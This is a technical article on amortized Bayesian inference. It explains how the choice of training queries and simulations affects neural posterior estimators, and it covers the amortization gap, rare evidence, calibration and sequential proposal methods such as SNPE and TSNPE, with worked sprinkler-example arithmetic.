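# Choosing the training questions for amortized inference networks

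## Amortized inference and its training questions

Bayesian inference uses probability theory to work out how likely unobserved facts are, given observed ones. For example, a physicist might use it to fit a simulator's parameters to a measurement. The computation is often slow, and the physicist has to repeat it for each new measurement. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network once on many example questions. The network can then answer each new question of the same kind in a single pass. Training can't cover every possible question, so the choice of examples affects which answers the network gets right.

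### Rain, sprinkler, wet grass

A standard teaching example has three yes-or-no facts: whether it rained, whether the sprinkler was on, and whether the grass is wet. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (Alpaydın, 2010) gives rain a probability of 0.4 and the sprinkler, independently, a probability of 0.2. These are the priors, the probabilities before anyone looks at the grass. The likelihood is the probability of the observation given the hidden facts. Wet grass has a likelihood of 0.95 after both rain and sprinkler, and 0.9 after the sprinkler alone. (Setting it to 0.9 for rain alone and 0.1 for neither reproduces Alpaydın's answers.) The prior and likelihood together make a generative model, a probabilistic model or simulator that produces hidden variables and the data they cause.

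| Rain | Sprinkler | Prior | Likelihood of wet grass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 |
| no | yes | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.108 |
| yes | no | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.288 |
| no | no | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.048 |

The products add up to 0.52, the overall probability of wet grass. Suppose someone sees wet grass and wants to know whether the sprinkler was on. The question doesn't involve rain, so they add the two sprinkler rows to get 0.076 + 0.108 = 0.184. Summing over a variable outside the question is called marginalization. Dividing by 0.52 gives a posterior probability of 0.35 that the sprinkler was on, up from a prior of 0.2. If they then learn that it rained, only the two rain rows remain, and the posterior falls back to 0.076/0.364, or 0.21, because the rain already explains the wet grass.

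These answers are correct only for the model used. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* uses a version with a fourth variable, a cloudy sky, which influences both the sprinkler and the rain. In that version, the posterior probability that the sprinkler was on is 0.43 given wet grass and 0.19 given wet grass and rain.

### Why the exact answer is expensive

Two hidden yes-or-no variables make four rows, thirty make more than a billion, and a hundred make about 10^30. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning*, identify the sum over these rows, which came to 0.52 above, as the obstacle to exact posteriors. There are shortcuts for models with a convenient structure, such as a dependency graph that is nearly a tree. But Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, points out that computing such conditional probabilities is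 NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every model. With scientific simulators, researchers often can't even write down the likelihood and can only run the simulator and look at the output.

Researchers usually approximate the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move through the possible hidden states and collect samples from the posterior. Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Both methods must be rerun from scratch for each new observation.

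Amortization replaces the repeated search with a learned function. Wu and colleagues describe it as turning the optimization for each observation into a regression problem, in which a single network predicts the search's result from the observation. This can work because related problems share structure. In *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference*, Webb, Goliński and colleagues (2018) expect inference on one input to be informative about inference on a similar one. Simulation and training must come before the first answer, but *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) describes this trade as attractive because inference is then nearly instantaneous. On a set of standard benchmark tasks, the network in *OneFlowSBI* (Nautival, Ju and colleagues, 2026) trained in under ten minutes on a graphics processor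 and then drew 10,000 samples for any question in about two seconds or less.

### Queries and their distributions

A query is a question put to the network, consisting of the evidence given and the variable or statement asked about. "The grass is wet; was the sprinkler on?" is one query, and "the grass is wet and it rained; was the sprinkler on?" is another. In the three-variable example, each variable can be known to be true, known to be false, asked about or ignored, and at least one must be asked about, so there are 4^3 − 3^3 = 37 queries. With twenty variables, there are about 1.1 trillion.

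Most networks cover a much smaller set of queries, in which the target is fixed and only the observed values change. Nautival and colleagues widen this set by giving the network the status of each variable (observed, wanted or absent). *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) widens it further by giving the network a description of the priors and likelihoods along with the observations, so that the model becomes part of the query.

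For any set of queries, the training query distribution gives the probability of drawing each query during training. The deployment query distribution, which can differ from it, gives the probability of receiving each query once the network is in use.

### The training objective

Write c for a query, r(c) for its probability under the training query distribution, p(· | c) for the true posterior and q_φ(· | c) for the output of a network with parameters φ. Training searches for the φ that minimizes

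J(φ) = Σ_c r(c) · KL( p(· | c) ‖ q_φ(· | c) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping its two arguments changes its value, so there are two versions.

The forward divergence, KL(p ‖ q), averages log(p/q) over answers drawn from the true posterior p. It grows very large when the network gives little probability to an answer that is likely under p, so minimizing it tends to produce broad distributions that cover every plausible answer.

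The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), averages log(q/p) over answers drawn from the network's output. It grows large when the network puts probability where the true posterior has almost none, but increases little when the network leaves out a plausible answer.

The objective above uses the forward version, KL(p ‖ q), which can be minimized without computing the intractable posterior p. This divergence is the average of log p minus the average of log q, and the first part does not depend on φ. *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (Goliński, Wood and Rainforth, 2019) writes the remaining part as the average of −log q over hidden variables and data drawn together from the generative model, so one simulated pair is enough for a training step. The quantity −log q is the log score, counted here as a loss. Even a perfect posterior has some log loss, because the hidden variable is uncertain, and the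 divergence equals the loss in excess of that amount.

### When the weights matter

If the network can give every query its own answer, and data and computing time are unlimited, each term of the sum reaches zero separately. Multiplying a term by 0.99 or 0.01 does not change where its minimum lies, so any training query distribution that gives every query some probability leads to the same network.

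Take away that freedom and the weights decide the answer. Consider two yes-or-no queries, A and B, whose true probabilities of "yes" are 0.9 and 0.1, and a network so limited that it must output one number q for both. With weight w on A and 1 − w on B, a "yes" turns up during training with probability

m = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)

and the expected log loss is −m log q − (1 − m) log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives q = m. Natural logarithms give the following excess losses, in units that statisticians call nats.

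| Weight w on A | Answer q | Excess loss on A | Excess loss on B | Average in training | Average if A and B arrive equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.0003 | 1.689 | 0.017 | 0.845 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.025 | 1.238 | 0.146 | 0.632 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

The top row has by far the best training loss, but its answer to B is badly wrong. Someone who monitored only the average loss would not notice the problem until B made up more than one in a hundred queries. Even weighting is no safer in general, since it gives a useless 0.5 for both queries, and a user who asks A 99 times out of 100 would be far better off with 0.892. The rows can't be ranked without some idea of the query distribution in deployment.

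Goliński and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution over datasets in the objective is "chosen somewhat arbitrarily". It determines how much the network prioritizes a good answer for one dataset over another, and they consider other choices equally valid. Their method estimates the posterior average of a known function f, such as the loss from a decision. For a non-negative f, it needs a network that matches the posterior multiplied by f. The usual average of the divergence over datasets would require a normalizing constant for each dataset, which is as hard to compute as the original problem. They therefore weight each dataset in proportion to its constant, so that the constants cancel and each simulated pair's term in the training objective is multiplied by the value of f. Datasets with larger constants then count for more. This is acceptable because, finite capacity aside, the optimum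 is still zero divergence on every dataset.

That proviso about capacity matters a lot in practice, and simulations and computing time are limited too. Nautival and colleagues cap training at 30,000 simulations because scientific simulators often take a lot of computation to run. A kind of query with a training probability of one in a thousand would appear about thirty times in 30,000 draws, which gives a network of any size little to learn from. Limited computing time also affects rare queries, because a query's influence on the parameters at each step is proportional to its probability, so the network's answers to rare queries improve slowly.

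Some errors come from the network's design rather than from scarcity or the weights, and reweighting the training queries would not fix them. Webb and colleagues show that some common designs build in false independence assumptions, so the network cannot represent the true posterior even if its neural components have infinite capacity. For example, given wet grass, the posterior probability of rain is 0.70 and that of the sprinkler is 0.35. A network that treated the two as independent would give both together a probability of about 0.25, but the correct value, from the table of products, is 0.076/0.52, or about 0.15.

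### The amortization gap

Researchers call the accuracy lost by sharing one network across many queries the amortization gap. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, introduced the term for variational autoencoders, models that learn a generator of data and an inference network side by side. They measured quality by a lower bound L on the log probability of the data, whose shortfall equals the reverse divergence from the true posterior. With q* as the best distribution that the chosen family could offer for one data point, and q as the network's actual output, the total error splits in two:

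log p(x) − L[q] = ( log p(x) − L[q*] ) + ( L[q*] − L[q] )

The first bracket is the approximation gap, the error due to the choice of family. The second is the amortization gap, which a separate search for each data point would remove. With a simple normal family, the approximation and amortization gaps were about equal on images of handwritten digits, at 1.43 and 1.34 nats. They were 3.06 and 4.22 on pictures of clothing, and 14.75 and 37.47 on a simplified set of colour photographs, so amortization was the larger problem on harder data. A bigger inference network reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 on digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on clothing. These are old results on small models, but it is still of interest that the losses arose on data the network had trained on, since Cremer and colleagues computed the gaps on the training set.

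In the example with A and B, the approximation gap is zero because a separate search for each would find 0.9 and 0.1 exactly. All the excess loss in the table is therefore amortization gap, and for B it falls from 1.689 to 0.368 as the weights become more equal. The amortization gap on a query depends on how often training drew that query. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) includes this dependence in its definition of the gap, and the ordinary gap is the special case in which the training loss weights all simulated data equally.

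Nautival and colleagues measured the effect of sharing one network across different kinds of query. On a model of predator and prey populations, they compared this general network with four specialists of the same architecture, each trained on a single kind. The general network nearly matched the specialist at inferring birth and death rates from population counts. Most of its shortfall was in predicting the counts from the rates. That task has twenty outputs, compared with four for inferring the rates, and it made up 20 percent of the general network's training queries but all of its specialist's. The task's difficulty and its small share of the training queries probably both contributed, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

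A designer can also shrink the gap by changing the network instead of the queries. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) analyses networks that infer an unknown function from n example points. When the network only averages its representations of the points, one component of the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When it also pools their products, the rate improves to 1/n^2. The measured rates were fairly close, at n^−0.81 and n^−1.75. However, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an over-expressive inference network generalizes worse to new data, and recommends deliberately restricting the network's capacity.

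The objective places no constraint on the answer to a query with zero training probability, because its term in the sum is multiplied by zero. Any sensible answer to such a query has to come from how the network generalizes. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives an example with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each data point with a few active hidden variables. With an extra encoder layer, the network recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly on the kind of data used in training. On a combination of hidden variables that was absent from training, the same network was completely wrong, assigning every point to combinations from training.

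## Simulating questions from the prior and the model

A generative model can produce the training questions. Each run of the simulator starts from known parameters and generates data, so it provides both a question (the data) and its answer (the parameters) without solving an inference problem. The basic algorithm of this kind is neural posterior estimation.

### The algorithm

Write θ for the hidden parameters and x for the data. One training step runs as follows.

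1. Draw θ from the prior p(θ).
2. Run the simulator with θ to get data x.
3. Feed x to the network, which outputs a distribution q_φ(· | x) over parameters.
4. Find the probability (or density) that this distribution gives to the θ from step 1, and take −log q_φ(θ | x) as the loss.
5. Adjust the network's own parameters φ slightly to reduce the loss.

After the network has trained for many steps on fresh draws, a researcher can give it a real measurement and get an approximate posterior. In the sprinkler example, each draw is a simulated day. The network receives the state of the grass and outputs a probability that the sprinkler was on, and the loss compares this probability with whether the sprinkler was on in the simulation. The sprinkler was on in about 35 percent of the simulated days with wet grass, so outputting 0.35 for wet grass gives the lowest average loss.

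The idea comes from two literatures. For models written as dependency graphs or programs, Webb and colleagues cite inference networks by Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2013), Paige and Wood (2016), and Le, Baydin and Wood (2017). Le, Baydin and Wood called their approach inference compilation, since a compiler also does slow work once so that later runs are fast. In their network, every random choice depends on all the earlier ones. That is general enough to represent the true posterior, but Webb and colleagues object that it ignores known structure in the model, which reduces accuracy when training time or network size is limited. For scientific simulators, Ko and Domke cite Papamakarios and Murray (2016), whose title includes the phrase "ε-free inference". The ε is the tolerance in an older method, approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps only simulations whose output falls within ε of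 the real measurement.

### Why this loss leads to the posterior

The average loss over simulated pairs is

L(φ) = E_{θ ~ p(θ)} E_{x ~ p(x | θ)} [ −log q_φ(θ | x) ]

A pair (θ, x) turns up with probability p(θ) p(x | θ). By the rules of probability this equals p(x) p(θ | x), where p(x) is the prior predictive distribution, the distribution of data obtained by drawing parameters from the prior and then simulating. The same average can therefore start with the data:

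L(φ) = E_{x ~ p(x)} E_{θ ~ p(θ | x)} [ −log q_φ(θ | x) ]

Adding and subtracting log p(θ | x) inside the brackets gives

L(φ) = E_{x ~ p(x)} [ KL( p(· | x) ‖ q_φ(· | x) ) ] + E_{x ~ p(x)} [ H( p(· | x) ) ]

H is the entropy of the true posterior. Even a perfect network has this loss, so training can reduce only the first term. This term is the objective J from the previous section, with the prior predictive distribution as the training query distribution.

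In the sprinkler example, the entropy is 0.650 nats for wet grass and 0.146 for dry grass. Wet grass has probability 0.52, so the constant is 0.408 nats. A network with an average loss of 0.41 nats is therefore nearly perfect, even though its loss is well above zero.

The derivation depends on the change of order between the first two lines, which is valid because the θ that generated a simulated dataset is an exact draw from the true posterior for that dataset. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* that this holds only when the data come from the assumed model. Real measurements come without their θ, so they can't replace simulations in step 2.

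### Reweighting the data and changing the prior

Someone who wants better answers about wet grass could train more on wet days or simulate more days with the sprinkler on, since those tend to be wet. These two changes affect the learned answer differently.

| Training set | Wet days | Wet days with sprinkler on | Learned answer for wet grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 days simulated from the prior | 5,200 | 1,840 | 0.35 |
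| The same days, after discarding nine in ten dry ones | 5,200 | 1,840 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 days simulated with a sprinkler probability of 0.5 | 6,700 | 4,600 | 0.69 |

Discarding dry days raises the share of wet days in training from 52 to 92 percent without touching the mix of sprinkler days among them. In general, multiplying the loss by a weight w(x) that depends only on the data gives

L_w(φ) = E_{x ~ p(x)} [ w(x) · ( KL( p(· | x) ‖ q_φ(· | x) ) + H( p(· | x) ) ) ]

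The true posterior still minimizes the loss for each x where w(x) is positive. The weights matter only when the network, the data or the computing time is limited, as in the example with queries A and B.

Drawing θ from another distribution p̃(θ), called a proposal, changes the target itself. The network then learns

p̃(θ | x) ∝ p(θ | x) · p̃(θ) / p(θ)

Raising the sprinkler's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies its prior odds, and therefore its posterior odds, by four. More training only brings the network closer to 0.69, which is the wrong answer for someone whose prior is 0.2.

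A researcher can safely discard simulations because of their output, such as a simulated measurement far from anything of interest, but discarding them because their parameters look implausible changes the prior. Reweighting can only reuse simulations that the prior has already produced. A proposal distribution can generate new ones where they are needed, but it changes the target, so researchers have developed corrections for this.

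Mittal and colleagues study another way to choose the training data more freely. The reverse divergence averages over the network's own output, so training needs datasets but not the parameters that generated them. The datasets can come from any source, including real measurements, and the target is still the posterior under the assumed model. However, the researcher must be able to compute the prior and the likelihood, which is impossible for many simulators.

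In one experiment, the data came from a Gaussian process, a distribution over random functions, but the assumed model was a different nonlinear regression model. A reverse-divergence network trained on simulations from the assumed model had a prediction error of 0.120. Training it on the Gaussian process data instead reduced the error to 0.055. On linear data, the same switch made almost no difference (0.347 and 0.346).

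The forward-divergence network, which had to train on simulations, had an error of 8.557 on the Gaussian process data. A forward network also did badly without the mismatch, scoring 16.11 against 0.39 for a reverse one on one-dimensional problems simulated from the assumed nonlinear model, so the mismatch should not be blamed for most of the error. Mittal and colleagues suspect that the forward version averages over several distinct parameter settings that fit equally well. The ranking also depends on the problem. When the task was to find the centres of two clusters, the forward network's samples were closer than the reverse network's to those from Markov chain Monte Carlo, at a squared distance of 1.20 against 3.00.

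### Sampling whole models

The prior and the likelihood can vary during training too. Ko and Domke first draw a model for each training task, with 1 to 16 parameters and 1 to 256 observations. The model has one of four kinds of prior and a likelihood from five forms, which cover continuous measurements, yes-or-no outcomes and counts of successes. Half of the models with more than one observation mix several of these forms. They then draw parameters from that prior and data from that likelihood, as in ordinary neural posterior estimation. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 128 tasks each, or 12.8 million tasks with no repeats, and took under 24 hours on one graphics processor.

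The model m is part of the query here, so p(θ | x, m) is the same however often training draws m. The distribution over models only changes how much weight each query gets in training, so choosing it freely does not mean training on the wrong prior.

Suppose that half of the simulated days use a sprinkler probability of 0.2 and half use 0.5. A network that receives this number as an input learns to answer 0.35 or 0.69 to wet grass, as appropriate. A network that sees only the grass learns 0.54, which is correct for neither. It has learned the posterior for a single blended prior of 0.35. (Some methods deliberately train on such a broadened prior, to protect against errors in the model.)

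Ko and Domke were free to choose the weights for convenience. In 60 percent of draws they favour models with many parameters and few observations, which were the hard ones under uniform sampling, so about one task in twenty has a single observation, compared with one in 256 if all sizes were equally likely. They also divide each task's loss by its number of parameters, since the largest models would otherwise dominate training.

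Mittal and colleagues widen the range of queries less. Each of their networks handles one type of model, with a fixed family of priors and likelihoods, but some accept up to 100 input features. For smaller problems, the unused features and parameters are set to zero. This flexibility reduces accuracy. On one-dimensional nonlinear regression, a reverse-divergence network trained only on problems of that size had an error of 0.39, while one that also had to handle larger problems had an error of 0.99. Fitting each dataset separately gave an error of 0.36 in both experiments.

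### Rare evidence

When training examples are simulated from the prior predictive distribution, each kind of data appears in proportion to its probability under that distribution. If a region of possible data has a prior predictive probability of 0.00001, a million simulations will put about 10 examples there.

Ten examples give only a rough estimate of the posterior. If the question has a yes-or-no answer with a true posterior of 0.35, the frequency of "yes" among ten examples has a standard error of 0.15, so it could easily come out at 0.2 or 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.015 requires 1,000 examples and therefore 100 million simulations, which would take more than three years at one second each. Under the cap of 30,000 simulations that Nautival and colleagues adopted, the region has a 74 percent chance of getting no examples.

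Besides learning from those ten examples, a network generalizes from similar data elsewhere. This often works because posteriors tend to change gradually as the data change. When it fails, training does little to correct the error, since even an enormous excess loss of 5 nats throughout the region adds only 0.00005 nats to the average loss. Yet a measurement that the model rarely produces may be the one a researcher most wants to understand.

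In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) tested what happens as training is spread over more possibilities. Each task was to recover the 20 coefficients of a linear regression from 10 to 30 noisy observations. The coefficients always came from a fixed list of K vectors, each equally likely. They compared two networks, Deep Sets and the Set Transformer, with ridge regression, a standard method that treats each task separately. Deep Sets adds up a learned summary of each observation, while the Set Transformer also lets the observations interact. The errors below are squared distances from the true coefficients, averaged over 200 test tasks. Coverage is the fraction of true values inside the networks' 95 percent intervals.

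| Possible vectors (K) | Ridge error | Deep Sets error | Deep Sets coverage | Set Transformer error | Set Transformer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.027 | 0.248 | 0.980 | 0.043 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 5.245 | 1.031 | 0.928 | 0.102 | 0.980 |
| 50 | 4.822 | 6.242 | 0.315 | 2.370 | 0.623 |

The test tasks came from the same process as the training tasks, so a mismatch between them doesn't explain the error. The vectors lie so far apart, compared with the noise, that the exact posterior would pick out the right one almost every time even at K = 50, so nearly all of the error comes from the networks. For a given number of training tasks, each vector appears a tenth as often at K = 50 as at K = 5. Limited network capacity probably also contributed, since Deep Sets, the simpler design, ended up worse than ridge regression.

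### Calibration averaged over simulations

In that experiment the failures were widespread enough to show up in average coverage. Errors confined to rare data are much harder to detect this way. The usual check draws parameters from the prior, simulates data, and uses the network to compute, say, a 90 percent interval for each parameter. It then measures how often the interval contains the true value. With a perfect posterior the fraction is 0.90, and with an overconfident network it is typically lower.

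The score is an average over the prior predictive distribution, with the same weights as the training loss. If the network's intervals never contained the truth in the region with probability 0.00001, but had the correct 0.9 coverage elsewhere, average coverage would fall from 0.9 to 0.899991. A check on 200 simulated datasets would have only a 0.2 percent chance of including at least one from the region.

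Common errors can also cancel out. For example, a network might ignore the grass and always give a probability of 0.2 that the sprinkler is on. This network is perfectly calibrated on average, because the sprinkler is on in 20 percent of simulated days. But its answer is too low for wet grass and too high for dry grass, where the true posterior is 0.03. This failure does show up in the log loss, which is 0.500 nats instead of 0.408.

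Checking different kinds of data separately avoids much of the problem. Ko and Domke did this for 200 simulated tasks in three groups. On 120 tasks within the training ranges, the 90 percent intervals contained 87.5 percent of the true values, which is slightly overconfident. They contained 57 percent on 40 tasks with 384 to 1,024 observations, above the training maximum of 256, and 74 percent on 40 tasks with 24 to 64 parameters, above the maximum of 16. If one task in a hundred had come from the group with too many observations and the rest from within the training ranges, the overall figure would have been 87.2 percent, too close to 87.5 percent for anyone to notice the poor results in that group.

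Going beyond the range isn't always harmful. On another 64 tasks, with 320 to 400 observations, coverage was 90.7 percent. Posteriors generally narrow as observations accumulate, so perhaps the network's errors only become large relative to the width of its intervals when there are even more observations.

Checking groups separately requires knowing which groups to separate. For data that are rare under a fixed model, these checks also need simulations from the rare region, which are as hard to obtain for testing as for training.

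### Away from the training regime

Shreshtth and colleagues also tested the same two designs on different kinds of noise. The task was again linear regression with 20 coefficients, this time drawn independently from a wide normal distribution, with 600 test tasks for each kind of noise. On normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, Deep Sets had an error of 6.86 and the Set Transformer 1.72. Errors were highest when one noise value in five came from a separate cluster with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. Deep Sets' error rose to 9.99, and the Set Transformer's nearly doubled to 3.36. Skewed noise had little effect on the Set Transformer, with errors between 1.54 and 1.73.

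Normal noise with a standard deviation of 3 barely changed the errors either (7.17 and 1.56), so the shape of the noise probably mattered more than its size. These errors show how performance varies with the noise, but they are weaker evidence of how much a mismatch between training and test noise harms performance, because the paper is unclear about which noise the networks trained on.

The larger errors were hard to detect from coverage. In the worst case, the 95 percent intervals still contained 95.3 percent of the true values for Deep Sets and 95.5 percent for the Set Transformer. With normal noise they had contained 98.0 and 98.4 percent, so the intervals were already too wide and could still reach 95 percent coverage when the errors grew.

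In a further test, Shreshtth and colleagues trained a network on sparse regression problems with 400 to 500 observations, then tested it on problems with 50 to 1,000. When a fifth of the true coefficients were zero, the standard deviation of its estimates across repeated datasets fell from 0.530 at 50 observations to 0.062 at 1,000. The standard deviation should fall as observations increase, but it measures only the stability of the estimates, since it would be zero for a network that gave the same wrong answer every time.

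Ko and Domke tested the effect of missing training questions more cleanly, by removing some on purpose. They trained networks on 12 of 16 pairings of prior and likelihood. Every prior and every likelihood still appeared in training, but four combinations did not. On those four, the error in the posterior mean was 0.072, compared with 0.052 for networks trained on all 16. Performance on the other 12 hardly changed. The networks had evidently learned something about each component that carried over to new combinations, though they were moderately less accurate on them.

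If the likelihood is computable, importance sampling can correct some of the network's errors after training. It draws samples from the network's answer and weights each by its prior times its likelihood, divided by the density the network gave it. On problems with 400 or 512 observations, this reduced the distance to a reference posterior from 0.027 to 0.0013. On problems with 24 or 32 parameters, it reduced the distance only from 0.031 to 0.024, while a Markov chain Monte Carlo run of about five minutes reached 0.012.

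## Choosing which simulations to run

Drawing parameters from the prior can waste most of a simulation budget. One detailed model of a brain cell has 20 unknown parameters and outputs 35 statistics, such as the time to the first spike. In *Truncated proposals for scalable and hassle-free simulation-based inference*, Deistler, Gonçalves and Macke (2022) found that about 99.98 percent of simulations from the prior left at least one statistic undefined, for instance because the cell never fired. At that rate, 30,000 simulations would yield about six with every statistic defined. A researcher with one recording to explain would rather simulate parameters that could plausibly have produced it.

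### Sequential neural posterior estimation

Sequential neural posterior estimation (SNPE) uses the network's own answers to find such parameters. Write x_o for the observation of interest.

1. Train the network on simulations from the prior, as in ordinary neural posterior estimation.
2. Feed x_o to the network and take its output as the proposal p̃(θ).
3. Draw new parameters from the proposal and simulate data from them.
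4. Retrain the network, correcting for the proposal.
5. Return to step 2 until the simulation budget runs out.

The correction is necessary because a network trained on draws from p̃ learns the posterior for someone whose prior is p̃.

A parameter with two values shows what the correction has to do. Suppose θ is 1 with prior probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the likelihood of x_o is 0.8 if θ is 1 and 0.2 if θ is 0. The true posterior probability that θ is 1 is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 0.308. Now suppose the researcher runs 1,000 simulations, drawing θ from a proposal that gives each value a probability of 0.5.

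| θ | Simulations | Simulations that produce x_o | Weight p(θ)/p̃(θ) | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 |
| 0 | 500 | 100 | 1.8 | 180 |

Without a correction, the network learns 400/500, or 0.8. The weighted counts give 80/260, which is 0.308 again.

The three main versions of SNPE make this correction at different points. SNPE-A (Papamakarios and Murray, 2016) corrects after training. The network learns a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.2/1.8 gives odds of 0.444, or a probability of 0.308. SNPE-B (Lueckmann and colleagues, 2017) multiplies each simulation's loss by its weight during training, so the network learns 0.308 directly.

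SNPE-C comes from Greenberg, Nonnenmacher and Macke (2019), in *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-free Inference*. It treats the network's output q as the true posterior and converts it, inside the loss, into the answer that would be right under the proposal:

q̃(θ | x) ∝ q(θ | x) · p̃(θ) / p(θ)

An output of 0.308 converts to 0.8, which matches the simulated frequency, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.308.

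In this example all three methods give the same estimate from the same counts, and none can correct for having too few simulations at parameter values the proposal rarely draws. If the proposal gave θ = 1 a probability of 0.99, only about two of the 1,000 simulations would have θ = 0 and produce x_o. Two such simulations would give the right estimate, but one would give 0.47 and four would give 0.18. There is a 14 percent chance of getting none, in which case the estimate is 1.

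### What the corrections cost

With continuous parameters and real networks, the choice of method matters much more. SNPE-A computes its correction with a formula that requires a Gaussian proposal, a Gaussian or uniform prior, and a network that outputs mixtures of Gaussians. The formula can also fail. For Gaussians, it subtracts the proposal's precision (one divided by the variance) from the learned precision and adds the prior's. Suppose the prior has precision 1, the proposal has precision 10, and the data contribute 0.5. The network should learn 10.5, which the formula corrects to 1.5. If the network learns 8.9 instead, the corrected precision is −0.1, and no Gaussian has a negative precision. According to *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019), this can produce posteriors that do not integrate to 1 and cause runs to terminate early. In one of Greenberg and colleagues'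 comparisons, SNPE-A stopped after round six.

SNPE-B removes these restrictions, but its weights make training noisy. With the 0.99 proposal above, a simulation with θ = 0 gets 891 times the weight of one with θ = 1, so a few simulations dominate the updates. Greenberg and colleagues tested the methods on a problem whose posterior is two crescents, using ten rounds of 1,000 simulations. SNPE-B failed to capture the crescents, and SNPE-A could not learn fine structure until the final round. SNPE-C recovered both crescents. It can also reuse simulations from every round by adding up their losses, which SNPE-A cannot do.

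To convert q to q̃, SNPE-C needs a normalizing constant, which is often an intractable integral. Greenberg and colleagues avoid the integral by training the network to identify which value in a short list of parameter values produced the simulated data. (The two-valued example with a proposal of 0.5 is this task with two options.) The loss then depends only on the ratios of the network's densities at the listed values.

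Every listed value lies within the range the prior allows, so this loss does not penalize the network for placing probability outside that range. Researchers call this problem leakage. They can discard the samples that fall outside the range, but sometimes almost none remain. On a 31-parameter model of a neural circuit in crabs, Deistler and colleagues found that only 0.02 percent of SNPE-C's samples were inside the prior's range after two rounds. On the brain cell model, they found none among 10 million samples.

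*An efficient likelihood-free Bayesian inference method based on sequential neural posterior estimation* (2023) recommends remapping the parameters so that the network cannot output values outside the allowed range. Deistler and colleagues had already tried a similar remapping with SNPE-C on the crab model. It stopped the leakage but still gave a poor posterior, with probability concentrated at the edge of the allowed range, on parameters whose simulations did not resemble the data.

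Sequential neural likelihood learns the likelihood p(x | θ) instead of the posterior. It does not need the correction, because the likelihood does not depend on how often the researcher simulates each θ. However, it cannot produce a posterior in a single network pass, so the researcher has to run Markov chain Monte Carlo to get one from the learned likelihood.

### Truncated proposals

Deistler and colleagues' method, truncated sequential neural posterior estimation (TSNPE), keeps the ordinary loss and changes the proposal. It draws parameters from the prior and discards, before simulation, any that fall outside the smallest region containing, say, 99.99 percent of the network's current posterior for x_o. Suppose the prior is uniform over 1,000 values and x_o rules out all but 20. Truncation puts 50 times as many simulations on each of the 20 and leaves their relative probabilities the same,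 so the posterior for x_o needs no correction. *Sequential Neural Score Estimation* (2022) applies the same reasoning to diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise.

Truncation cannot help in the two-valued example, because neither value has a negligible posterior probability. Its main risk is excluding parameters that belong in the posterior, because later rounds no longer simulate them and the network keeps giving them too little probability. On most of six benchmark tasks, the region kept after truncation excluded less than 0.1 percent of samples from the true posterior. On a predator-prey model with 1,000 or 10,000 simulations, it excluded many, although plain neural posterior estimation and SNPE-C failed there too. Deistler and colleagues also warn that small errors could accumulate over ten or more rounds.

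Across the six tasks, with budgets from 1,000 to 100,000 simulations, SNPE-C and TSNPE performed about equally well, and both were more accurate overall than sampling from the prior. The benefit depended on how far the first rounds narrowed the search. On one task with 1,000 simulations, the truncated region was almost as wide as the prior, so truncation made little difference, whereas on the predator-prey model with 100,000 simulations, the region was much narrower and the gain was clear.

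TSNPE also succeeded on the two neuroscience models where SNPE-C had failed. It used 390,000 simulations for the crab circuit and 180,000 for the brain cell, and samples from both posteriors closely reproduced the data. For the brain cell, the network's coverage was poor after the first round, so Deistler and colleagues switched to an ensemble of ten networks to broaden the posterior before truncating further.

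### Selecting simulations by uncertainty

A proposal based on the current posterior favours likely parameters, but the network's density estimates may already be accurate for many of them. *Fast likelihood-free cosmology with neural density estimators and active learning* (2019) states that the best way to build such a proposal is an open question. One alternative is to score candidate parameters with an acquisition function, which estimates how useful each simulation would be, and simulate only the highest-scoring ones. *Sequential Neural Methods for Likelihood-free Inference* (2018) describes a version for learned likelihoods that scores candidates by uncertainty in the approximate posterior.

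Griesemer and colleagues (2024), in *Active Sequential Posterior Estimation for Sample-Efficient Simulation-Based Inference*, apply the idea to SNPE-C. The standard score, expected information gain, requires a prediction of each simulation's output, which a posterior network does not provide. They use disagreement instead. Randomly switching off parts of the network (a technique called dropout) produces many slightly different versions of it, much like an ensemble. The score is

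α(θ) = p̃(θ) · E_φ [ ( p̄(θ | x_o) − p(θ | x_o, φ) )² ]

where p(θ | x_o, φ) is the density from one version and p̄ is the average over versions. If half of the versions give a candidate a density of 0.9 and half give 1.1, the squared term is 0.01. Densities of 0.2 and 1.8 have the same average but a squared term of 0.64, so at equal proposal density this candidate scores 64 times as high. The factor p̃(θ) keeps the search away from parameters that are disputed but very unlikely.

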